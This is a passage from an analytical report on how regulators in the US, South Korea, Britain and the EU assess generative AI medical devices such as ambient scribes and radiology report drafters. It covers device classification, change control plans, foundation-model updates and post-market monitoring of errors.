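The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards, and how to handle changes to foundation models made by other companies. Its answers will affect how much developers have to prove in the initial examination.

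Reuter reported on 3 November that the agency planned to develop policy on generative devices. The agency does not appear to have issued draft guidance or announced a decision on the grid, the benchmarks or clinical confirmation by early December. Until it does, makers have to justify their evidence under the existing routes to market.

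## What do regulators outside the United States ask of generative outputs?

South Korea issued a guideline on generative medical devices in January 2025, 19 months before the FDA published its discussion paper. In July 2026 the UK's device regulator, the MHRA, issued guidance on software that writes up consultations, a common kind of product. Under similar rules in the two countries, software is a device if it adds a diagnosis or treatment of its own, but not if it only condenses what a clinician said. The European Union applies its general device rules and leaves most questions about generated text to notified bodies.

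### South Korea's guideline

South Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety (MFDS) published its guideline on generative AI medical devices on 24 January 2025, the day the country's Digital Medical Products Act took effect, according to MLex's *South Korea issues guidelines on generative AI-enabled medical devices* (2025). The law firm Shin & Kim's summary, *식약처, 세계 최초 생성형 인공지능 의료기기 허가·심사 가이드라인 발표* (2025), describes it as the first such guideline in the world.

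The guideline covers generative software used on patients for purposes such as diagnosing or treating a disease or predicting its course. Some of these products contain a medical foundation model, while others use an external foundation model, for instance by sending text to another company's server. The ministry plans to oversee the foundation model only when the product contains it, because an outside supplier may upgrade its model regardless of what the device maker intends.

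This is a workable answer to a question the FDA has left open. It also means that for many products nobody examines the foundation model separately, so the maker has to find the model's weaknesses by testing the finished product.

The ministry gives two examples of devices. One analyses large amounts of data from a patient's health record and generates a personalised treatment plan. The other analyses a recording of a patient's voice for early signs of Parkinson's disease and writes a clinical summary from the result. Its examples of non-devices are software that only records, searches, displays and summarises health records, and software that turns a clinician's spoken notes into text and a summary.

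Three of those four products produce summaries, so the form of the output does not determine whether a product is a device. The Parkinson's software is a device because it finds information in the recording that no one stated.

### What a Korean application must contain

The maker of a generative device must explain the scientific or clinical principle by which the model turns inputs into outputs. According to Shin & Kim, the application also describes the software version, the type of cloud service and any compatible commercial software. It must include precautions suited to generative AI, such as the need for a clinician to review the output.

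The ministry refers makers to language-model metrics for analytical performance and to scoring systems such as RADPEER for clinical evidence. The American College of Radiology developed RADPEER so that radiologists could grade one another's work. A second radiologist reads the same image and records whether they agree with the first. If they disagree, they also record whether the miss was understandable and whether it was likely to matter clinically.

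RADPEER would suit program C better than a word-overlap score, because the reviewer starts from the image and can treat a barely visible nodule differently from a large pneumothorax. It is less suited to invented content, because a reference to an earlier X-ray that was never taken is not a disagreement about what the image shows.

Shin & Kim list the kinds of evidence but give no pass marks or sample sizes. In its slides, the MFDS (2025) describes the guideline as case studies and advice on drafting an application. A maker can therefore learn from the guideline what to include in an application, but not how many serious errors the ministry will accept.

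The ministry has since added more general guidance. Shin & Kim's *식약처, 디지털의료기기 관련 가이드라인 6종 제개정* (2025) reports that it issued or revised six guidelines on digital medical devices in May 2025, partly to provide flow charts for deciding whether a product qualifies as one. MLex's *South Korea issues more guidelines on AI-applied medical products* (2025) reports that detailed rules on classifying and grading such products followed in November.

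South Korea has also authorised M4CXR, a real counterpart to program C that drafts preliminary chest X-ray reports. *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval* (Kim, 2026) reports that the ministry approved it as a Class 3 device, the second-highest of the country's four classes.

### When a consultation summary becomes a device in Britain

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a consultation and writes the notes. British officials have changed their minds about whether it is a device. In April 2025 NHS England, which runs the health service in England, held that software producing only transcripts was probably not a device but that software using generative AI to summarise "likely would qualify", according to HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025). On 29 July 2026 the regulator took the opposite view of summaries. The MHRA's *Ambient voice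 technology-enabled products* (2026) gives nine examples, including these:

| What the software does | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes or summarises a consultation for the clinician to review | No |
| Suggests clinical codes for conditions that somebody named aloud | No |
| Drafts a discharge letter from the conversation and the patient's record, adding nothing new | No |
| Writes the same summary, but the maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning" | Yes |
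| Offers "generated insights" that suggest diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
| Decides which follow-up tests are needed and orders them without a clinician | Yes |

The MHRA reasons that using a language model does not by itself give a product a medical purpose. This fits the law better than the 2025 position. But it means device law no longer covers a kind of software that can still invent or omit a symptom, and the MHRA itself calls hallucination a well-known behaviour of generative AI.

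If a doctor says "type 2 diabetes" and the software offers the matching code, it has only looked up a term. But it has in effect made a diagnosis if it offers the same code after a patient describes thirst and weight loss. The MHRA's example covers only the first case, where the code matches a term someone used.

Reminders are harder to classify. The MHRA allows a scribe that is not a medical device to prompt the clinician about potentially missing data. However, NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* asks suppliers for guardrails against users telling the software to identify missing parts of a consultation, especially if the product is not registered as a device. A prompt that the allergy field is empty seems acceptable under both, but pointing out that nobody asked about chest pain is closer to clinical advice.

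The MHRA does not accept a general disclaimer such as "this product is not for diagnosis" if the maker makes or implies medical claims elsewhere, including on its website or in sales presentations. In the "generated insights" example, the maker disclaims any clinical suggestions in its labelling and adds an on-screen warning, but the software is still a device because the maker built and advertised the feature.

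These rules apply in England, Scotland and Wales. EU device law applies in Northern Ireland, so a scribe could have a different legal status there.

### What the health service must do about non-devices

An English hospital that buys a non-device scribe must do much of the safety work itself. Under the NHS England guidance, it needs a clinical safety officer, a hazard log and a plan for monitoring accuracy, and its staff must review and approve each output before anyone acts on it. The supplier must complete a separate safety case. These duties also apply to pilots, which may last no more than four months.

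Nobody outside the hospital and the supplier may have tested an ambient voice product. NHS England keeps a registry of suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves and officials check only that the paperwork is complete. In their joint letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England and the MHRA tell boards to understand what their chosen product can do and to review any new function that might turn it into a medical device.

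Officials are also looking for harm from tools already in use. Pulse's *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme* reports that the MHRA has asked family doctors to report inaccuracies in AI tools to the scheme and warned them about hallucination in summaries. England's health safety investigator has opened an investigation into these products, according to *AVT* (2026), a note by the law firm Mills & Reeve.

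### What the AI Airlock found

In the MHRA's AI Airlock programme, companies and the regulator try out device rules on real products. The MHRA's *AI Airlock pilot cohort* describes a Philips function in the pilot that, much like program B, drafts the summary section of a radiology report from the radiologist's findings. The programme's second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven products.

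The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes tests of TORTUS, an ambient scribe. The tests found signs of output beyond the product's stated purpose in about 39% of real notes with its guardrails off, and in 20% with them on. At the lower rate, a doctor who sees 30 patients a day would get about six such notes daily.

That figure needs careful interpretation because the MHRA refers to "possible" out-of-scope output, which may include much that is harmless. The companies also ran the tests and analysed the results themselves, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*. But a company has no obvious reason to exaggerate how often its own product goes out of scope, and the result agrees with the experiment by Weissman and colleagues, in which written instructions failed to keep models from giving device-like advice.

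TORTUS tested two safeguards. The Shell, which removes invented content, worked both in simulation and on real notes. The other, which blocks hostile instructions meant to manipulate the model, significantly reduced out-of-scope output in simulation but made no significant difference in practice, because real clinicians weren't trying to manipulate the software. The fall from 39% to 20% is therefore probably due more to the Shell. Testing only against hostile users would have made the product seem much better protected than it was.

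The software also achieved a precision of 0.989 in real use. Precision normally means the share of a program's output that is correct, so about one item in 90 was wrong. It does not count omissions. Participants in the MHRA's workshops worried that accuracy this high would lead clinicians to check less carefully over time. They considered tracking how long clinicians spend on review and how much clinicians edit. These measures are imperfect because a doctor may also edit little when the note is good.

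Numan, a weight-loss service, has an AI assistant whose features each seemed low-risk on their own. Workshop participants considered the assistant a medical device once it combined blood results, a long-term memory of the patient and advice tailored to a condition. A company that checks the legal status of each new feature separately could miss the effect of combining them.

The Airlock did not settle what counts as "direct diagnosis" when the output is prose, though the phrase helps determine a device's class in British law. The MHRA compares telling someone that they appear to have iron deficiency anaemia with noting that their haemoglobin is low. The first is more clearly a diagnosis, but either could lead the person to act.

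### The national commission

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) in September 2025, and the commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. They are advice to the government, which promised a separate response but appears not to have issued one by early December.

The commission wants new AI models to reach patients in stages. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to learner drivers' L-plates. A model would start under close supervision and receive fuller authorisation based on its results in practice. Like the FDA's idea of examining devices as clinicians are examined, the proposal is modelled on how people qualify, but it puts more weight on supervised work than on the examination. The commission also asks for continuous monitoring, a public source of safety information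 about each device, and stronger enforcement powers.

Two of the National Commission's proposals bear directly on scribes. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the commission found that many AI products enter the market as class I devices based only on the manufacturer's own assurance, which leaves their risks poorly understood, and that some may need more oversight. It also wants a revised definition of a medical device, so the boundary the MHRA set in July may change again.

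### What EU guidance leaves to notified bodies

The European Union appears to have no official device guidance specific to language models. The MDCG's guidance on software and on the AI Act covers generated text only in its general definitions of output and does not explain how to test a generated report. The narrative review *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication* reports that the EU, UK and US frameworks all concentrate on diagnostic AI and give limited guidance on generative tools for communication.

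For any device above class I, the notified body has to decide which errors in a text are serious, how many outputs experts should read, whether one run per case is enough, and how much of the grading a language model may do.

Leaving these judgements to assessors lets methods improve without new legislation. It also lets two notified bodies accept very different evidence for similar products, and hospitals may not notice because much of that evidence is unpublished.

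The World Health Organization's guidance on large multimodal models, which can process images and other data as well as text, is not binding. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, cites the organisation's warning that outputs can be false, inaccurate, biased or incomplete, and its emphasis on human verification. The experiments on automation bias show that human verification has limits.

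### One summary with a suggested diagnosis

Suppose a woman tells her doctor that she has been tired for months, and her record contains a blood test with low haemoglobin. An ambient scribe summarises the visit and includes both facts. A second version also adds the line "Suggested diagnosis: iron deficiency anaemia", although nobody in the room mentioned anaemia. The table shows how each jurisdiction's rules apply to the two versions.

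| Jurisdiction | Summary only | With the suggested diagnosis | Outside review of the second version before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Not a device | Probably a device, by analogy with the ministry's examples | Depends on its class |
| Great Britain | Not a device | Device | Yes if it allows "direct diagnosis" (class IIa); otherwise none (class I) |
| European Union | Uncertain; may not be a device | Device, at least class IIa | Yes, by a notified body |
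| United States | Probably not a device | Depends on how the software presents the suggestion | Only if it is a device outside the FDA's enforcement discretion |

All four would treat the added line as the part that matters. The differences begin with what the maker can do about it.

In the United States, the single suggestion is a problem because low haemoglobin has several possible causes, including chronic disease and inherited blood disorders. The FDA's enforcement discretion covers software that gives a single suggestion only when just one is clinically appropriate. The maker could instead list the likely causes, show the facts and guideline behind each, and argue that the software meets all four criteria and is not a device.

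The same redesign would probably not help in Great Britain. The MHRA classes "generated insights" as a device feature without considering whether the clinician can see the reasons for them, although one of its examples mentions that a report-drafting product shows little or none of its reasoning. Its exception for reference information fits a copy of the anaemia guideline better than a list of diagnoses for this patient. In the EU, software that makes a recommendation for an individual patient is a device, however clearly it shows the reasons.

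British law is less demanding at the next step, classification. A device falls in class IIa, and needs certification by an approved body (the British counterpart of a notified body), if it gives a diagnosis by itself, supplies decisive information for one, or is claimed to support a clinician's diagnostic work. The scribe's maker might argue that its suggestion is only a prompt and claim class I, where no outsider checks the product or its statement of purpose. The MHRA's definition seems broad enough to defeat that argument in most cases, but the Airlock found uncertainty about the definition, and a maker claiming class I initially decides for itself whether the device belongs there.

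The plain version of the scribe may also write the line about anaemia by accident. The MHRA does not consider that unintended output gives a product a new intended purpose, but it expects makers to design their products to stay within the stated one. A doctor could therefore read the same suggested diagnosis in notes from a certified device and from a scribe that no regulator has examined.

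## What happens when the model changes after authorisation?

When the FDA clears program A, it clears the version the maker tested. The test results apply to one set of weights, one threshold and certain makes of X-ray machine. If the maker retrains the model, those results no longer apply to the version hospitals use.

A retrained model can score better overall and still miss cases that the old version caught. Suppose the old version found 90 of 100 pneumothoraces in a test and the retrained version finds 92. The new version may have found seven that the old one missed, but missed five that the old one found. Radiologists who had learned where they could rely on the old version would not know about those five.

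### When a change needs a new submission

The maker of a device with 510(k) clearance needs a new submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. The rule for PMA devices is broader and generally covers any change that affects safety or effectiveness. The maker assesses each change and, if it decides that no submission is necessary, records the change in its own quality system. Changing the colour of program A's flag would probably need only a record, while retraining the model could easily need a submission.

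Developers of machine-learning software may want to retrain a model several times a year, and a submission each time would be slow. A change control plan lets the FDA review such changes in advance. The agency proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress added it to device law in December 2022. The detailed advice is in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The FDA's August 2025 version, which is the current one, recommends the same three parts:

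1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker plans and the performance the changed device must reach.
2. The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks fixed in advance.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device and must be satisfied with every change it lists. The maker can then release a listed change without asking the FDA again, provided it follows the protocol. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), two lawyers who summarised the August version, note that some modifications still require a new submission. According to the 2024 text, a new submission is likely to be needed for a significant change outside the plan, or for a listed change made without following the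 protocol. Departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could seek a seizure or an injunction.

The FDA also recommends that the label mention the plan and that the device's public summary describe the planned changes and their tests. Before buying a device, a hospital could then find out how far the device may change.

If another company uses the device as a predicate, it must compare its product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. This slows the gradual drift that the 510(k) route allows, although the changed version can become a predicate once the FDA clears it in a later submission.

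### Program A and a new scanner

Suppose program A is cleared for X-ray machines from three manufacturers, and hospitals start buying a portable machine from a fourth. The portable machine's images have a different contrast, and program A misses more findings on them. If program A's maker foresaw this, its plan might contain the following.

| Part of the plan | What the maker wrote |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Retrain the model on images from additional makes of X-ray machine, with the same output, patients and intended use |
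| Test protocol | Use test images from hospitals that supplied no training data. On the new machine, the lower end of the interval for sensitivity must exceed 85%. On the older machines, the interval must rule out a fall of more than three percentage points. Similar limits apply to specificity. |
| Impact assessment | Hospitals with the new machine benefit. Retraining could reduce accuracy on older machines, so the maker tests both, releases the update to a few hospitals first and keeps the old version ready to restore. |

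The retrained model finds 180 of 200 true cases from the new machine. The Wilson interval starts at 85.1%, so the model narrowly passes that test. The maker then runs both versions on the same 400 true cases from the older machines. The old version finds 360 and the new one 356, because it gains 8 cases and loses 12. The measured fall is only one percentage point, but the 95% interval for the change is

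−0.01 ± 1.96 × √(8 + 12 − (8 − 12)²/400)/400, or about −3.2 to +1.2 percentage points

The test has not ruled out a fall of more than three points, so the maker cannot release the update under the plan. It cannot keep adding test cases until the result improves, unless the protocol allowed for that. It can keep selling the old version, because the FDA does not count skipping a planned change as a departure from the plan. It can also ask the FDA to authorise a change the plan does not list, such as using the new weights only on the new machine.

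The plan would not cover an update that also detected rib fractures, because that would change the intended use.

### Why program C is harder

Program A's maker decides when its model changes. Program C may run on another company's foundation model, which that company can update for reasons unrelated to radiology. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists three sources of change that the FDA identifies in its August discussion paper: the device maker's own updates, continuing evolution of the model, and updates by the foundation model's developer.

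The maker can also alter every draft without changing the model. Suppose radiologists complain that C's drafts are too long, and the maker adds "be concise" to the prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each X-ray. The drafts get shorter, but the model may now leave out small nodules. Or suppose C retrieves a guideline on following up nodules. Replacing that file with a new edition could change the recommendation in every report that mentions a nodule.

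A small edit can have large effects in program A too, since its maker could change every result by moving the threshold. But the maker can recalculate sensitivity and specificity from the stored scores in seconds. For C, the maker has to generate new drafts and have a person or software grade them. If the supplier updates its model four times a year, experts would have to read about 12,000 drafts a year (3,000 for each version) to keep showing that the serious-error rate is below one in 1,000. Automatic grading would reduce the work, but only if the grader is accurate enough.

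Change control plans fit this situation poorly because the maker has to describe the changes in advance. Hall Render points out that generative systems may evolve in ways that are hard to specify beforehand. Program C's maker cannot describe a model that its supplier has not built yet. The plan could instead cover any later version of the model that passes a specified benchmark. That would be practical, but the FDA asks for specific, planned modifications, and it is unclear whether it would accept a description with so little detail about the new model.

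### Pinning, notice and repeated tests

A maker can reduce the problem through its contract with the supplier. Innolitics advises makers to negotiate version pinning and notice of changes. With version pinning, the device keeps using one dated version of the foundation model even when the supplier releases newer ones. Notice gives the maker time to test a replacement before the supplier withdraws the old version. Hall Render adds audit rights, incident response and contingency plans.

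Pinning a model version only postpones the change, because suppliers eventually retire old models. A maker can avoid that by running its own copy of a model whose weights are publicly available, though it then has to maintain and secure the copy. Pinning also doesn't freeze the prompt, the retrieved documents or the filters, so the maker needs version control for those as well.

Innolitics proposed in 2024 that makers rerun a standard test every night, which could reveal that a cloud supplier had changed its model without warning. If the new drafts differ sharply from the previous night's, the maker knows that something has changed.

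But the test may be too small to show whether the device has become less safe. Suppose an update triples the rate of serious errors from one to three in 1,000. The chance that 200 test reports contain none is

0.997²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

More than half of such tests would look perfect. A nightly rerun is therefore good for detecting large changes, but the maker still needs the full test before it adopts a new model. Sending the same cases to the supplier's servers every night also risks the cases ending up in the next model's training data, unless the contract prevents it.

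### What monitoring finds now

Even a frozen program can become less accurate as its surroundings change, which is called performance drift. For example, a hospital may start using program A in intensive care, where patients differ from those in the original test.

On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the real-world performance of AI devices, but it set no new requirements. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input On Real-World Performance Of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) says the questions covered performance metrics, data sources, what should trigger a reassessment and how people interact with the software.

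More than 100 comments arrived, and MedTech Dive reports that commenters disagreed about who should do the work. The industry group AdvaMed wanted the FDA to rely on existing quality-system rules and warned against duplicating them. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association suggested that locked models may not need monitoring after sale. That suggestion overlooks changes in patients and scanners, which can happen even when the model's weights are fixed.

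The American Hospital Association and the American College of Surgeons wanted manufacturers to be responsible for monitoring AI. The hospital association said that some hospitals, particularly rural ones, may lack the staff to do it. Manufacturers are better placed to run large tests, but they usually cannot find out that a missed nodule turned out to be cancer unless the hospital shares the patient's record, which raises questions of consent and privacy. Monitoring by manufacturers alone would therefore measure the software's output better than its effect on patients.

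Recalls give some idea of which problems the current system catches. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025, *JAMA Health Forum*) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them (about 6%). Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls were more common among devices with no reported clinical validation.

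The early recalls suggest that testing before sale missed faults that ordinary use soon exposed. That can support either more testing before sale or closer monitoring afterwards. The link between recalls and missing validation favours more testing, but it is only a correlation, and devices with and without validation may differ in other ways. The number of recalls is also a poor measure of how often AI models fail, because a recall can concern another part of the device and an unreported fault may never lead to one.

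This record probably contains very little about generated text, because the FDA has authorised few, if any, generative devices. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that it had not yet authorised one, which is hard to reconcile with UpDoc's statement that its cleared product uses language models.

### Why an error in text may never become a device report

Suppose program C leaves a lung nodule out of a draft report, and the radiologist also misses it and signs. Fourteen months later another scan shows a cancer, and a doctor looks back at the first X-ray. The signed report carries the radiologist's name, so the hospital treats the miss as the radiologist's error. If the system did not save the draft, nobody can tell what the software wrote.

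For the FDA to hear about the error, somebody has to notice it, connect it with the draft, regard it as a device problem and report it. If half of such errors come to light, staff trace 30% of those to the draft, and they report 30% of the traced ones, the FDA hears about

0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.045, or 4.5% of the errors

These percentages are invented, but even moderate losses at each step leave few reports. If the radiologist catches the omission before signing, there is no injury and even less reason to report it, although the corrected error is useful evidence about the software.

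The maker may also be unable to reproduce the fault, because program C may write a correct draft the second time or the supplier may have replaced the model. To investigate, the maker needs the original draft, the radiologist's edits, the model version, the prompt and any retrieved documents.

The American Hospital Association wants the FDA to add AI-specific risks to its adverse event reporting, according to MedTech Dive. That would help staff classify errors they have already noticed. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, pointed to harms that traditional metrics rarely capture, such as extra visits and tests, and confusion over why a care plan changed.

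### What the FDA is considering

The August 2026 discussion paper describes ways to look for problems without waiting for reports. Crowell & Moring list three possible parts of a monitoring programme:

- The maker periodically repeats the device's benchmarks and compares the results with thresholds set in advance.
- Clinicians periodically review a sample of real inputs and outputs.
- The maker watches for drift caused by changes in the patients, the data or parts of the model.

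Results from before the device goes on sale would serve as the baseline. This could fill a gap in the current quality rules. Lenz says these rules require verification after release when the design changes. But a generative device may drift without any distinct change to trigger a new test.

Clinician review could find omissions that nobody reported, provided the reviewers see the X-ray as well as the draft. But it would find rare errors slowly. Suppose the software produces 1,000 drafts a day for a hospital group, one in 1,000 contains a serious error, and reviewers check ten drafts a day at random. They would find a serious error about once every 100 days, while the software would make about 100 in that time. The maker could find more errors by also selecting drafts that radiologists edited heavily, though this selection would miss errors that the radiologists overlooked.

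The FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. These agents could read every draft, but Hall Render reports that the FDA thinks they would need evaluation too. If they ran on the same foundation model as the device, one supplier update could affect both.

Arnold & Porter describe a range of possible controls on changes to the device, from a record in the maker's quality system to FDA authorisation before the change. The FDA separately asks how makers should detect and assess supplier-led updates, and Covington says the mechanisms the FDA mentions include contracts and technical controls. The agency has not decided which changes would need which level of control.

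### Confidential files on foundation models

The discussion paper also suggests how the FDA could learn about a foundation model that the device maker cannot inspect. The model's developer could voluntarily submit a confidential master file to the agency. With the developer's permission, a device maker could then refer to the file in its own submission without seeing everything in it.

The FDA already accepts such files for other products. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compares the idea to the situation of a company that makes gel capsules for drugs. The company may want to keep its ingredients secret from the drug maker, but the FDA needs to know them to assess the drug.

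According to Hall Render, a file could describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures, results on health benchmarks and in subgroups, and commitments about updates. Several device makers could rely on one file instead of each repeating the work. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each maker would still have to show that its finished device is safe and effective.

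Confidentiality may persuade suppliers to take part, but it limits how much the file can help device makers. If the file describes a weakness in reading portable X-rays, the FDA's reviewer will know about it but program C's maker may not, even though the maker designs the tests. A file also describes a particular model, so it needs updating whenever the model changes.

Suppliers may also be unwilling to participate. Innolitics quotes the FDA as referring to their "limited incentive to disclose". A supplier with millions of customers may see little reason to do extra work for a few device makers. Under the EU's amended AI Act, by contrast, suppliers to high-risk systems must agree in writing on what they will share.

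### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after it

The largest change the FDA is considering is to accept more uncertainty about a generative device's benefits and risks before sale, in return for stronger monitoring afterwards.

Innolitics makes the fullest case for this trade, arguing that it would save companies money and give the FDA more evidence. A study before sale measures one version of the model in one group of patients, months before launch, and the company has to pay for it before earning any revenue. Monitoring covers the versions in use and the patients they are used on, and it can catch failures that nobody predicted. The consultancy has a commercial stake and has lobbied for the trade since 2024, but its point about versions is strong, because even an excellent study soon goes out of date if a supplier replaces the model every few months.

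The main argument against the trade is that patients bear the extra uncertainty. Monitoring protects them only if it finds errors quickly and somebody acts on the results, and errors in text are hard to notice and easy to blame on the clinician. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are "still looser than they should be". She thinks vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but in her experience this does not always happen. A company also has less reason to look hard for faults once its product is earning money.

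The FDA may also lack the powers it would need to control models after sale. Lenz thinks the paper's proposals for this may require new legislation, whereas its proposals for testing before sale seem to fit existing processes. If the agency relaxed premarket testing before it could enforce the later controls, patients would face the resulting uncertainty without the protection those controls are meant to provide.

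Lenz points out that earlier FDA guidance on De Novo and PMA decisions already allowed data collected after sale to settle remaining questions about effectiveness. In her experience, the agency has been reluctant to leave those questions until after sale. This is one specialist's observation rather than a count of decisions, but it suggests that reviewers may not change what they accept just because guidance permits it.

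The trade is easier to defend when errors are obvious, their consequences are limited and the maker has agreed in advance when it will withdraw the device. Program C meets none of these conditions by default, but the FDA could impose some of them. Suppose experts have found no serious errors in 300 drafts. The true rate could still be as high as one in 100. The FDA might allow sale to a few hospitals on condition that a second radiologist independently reads the X-rays behind the first 3,000 drafts. If the true rate were one in 100, those drafts would contain about 30 serious errors, and the second radiologist could catch many of them before they harmed anyone. If the second radiologist found no serious errors, the upper limit would fall to about one in 1,000.

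The maker would have to pin the foundation model throughout, because an update after 2,000 drafts would mean starting the count again.
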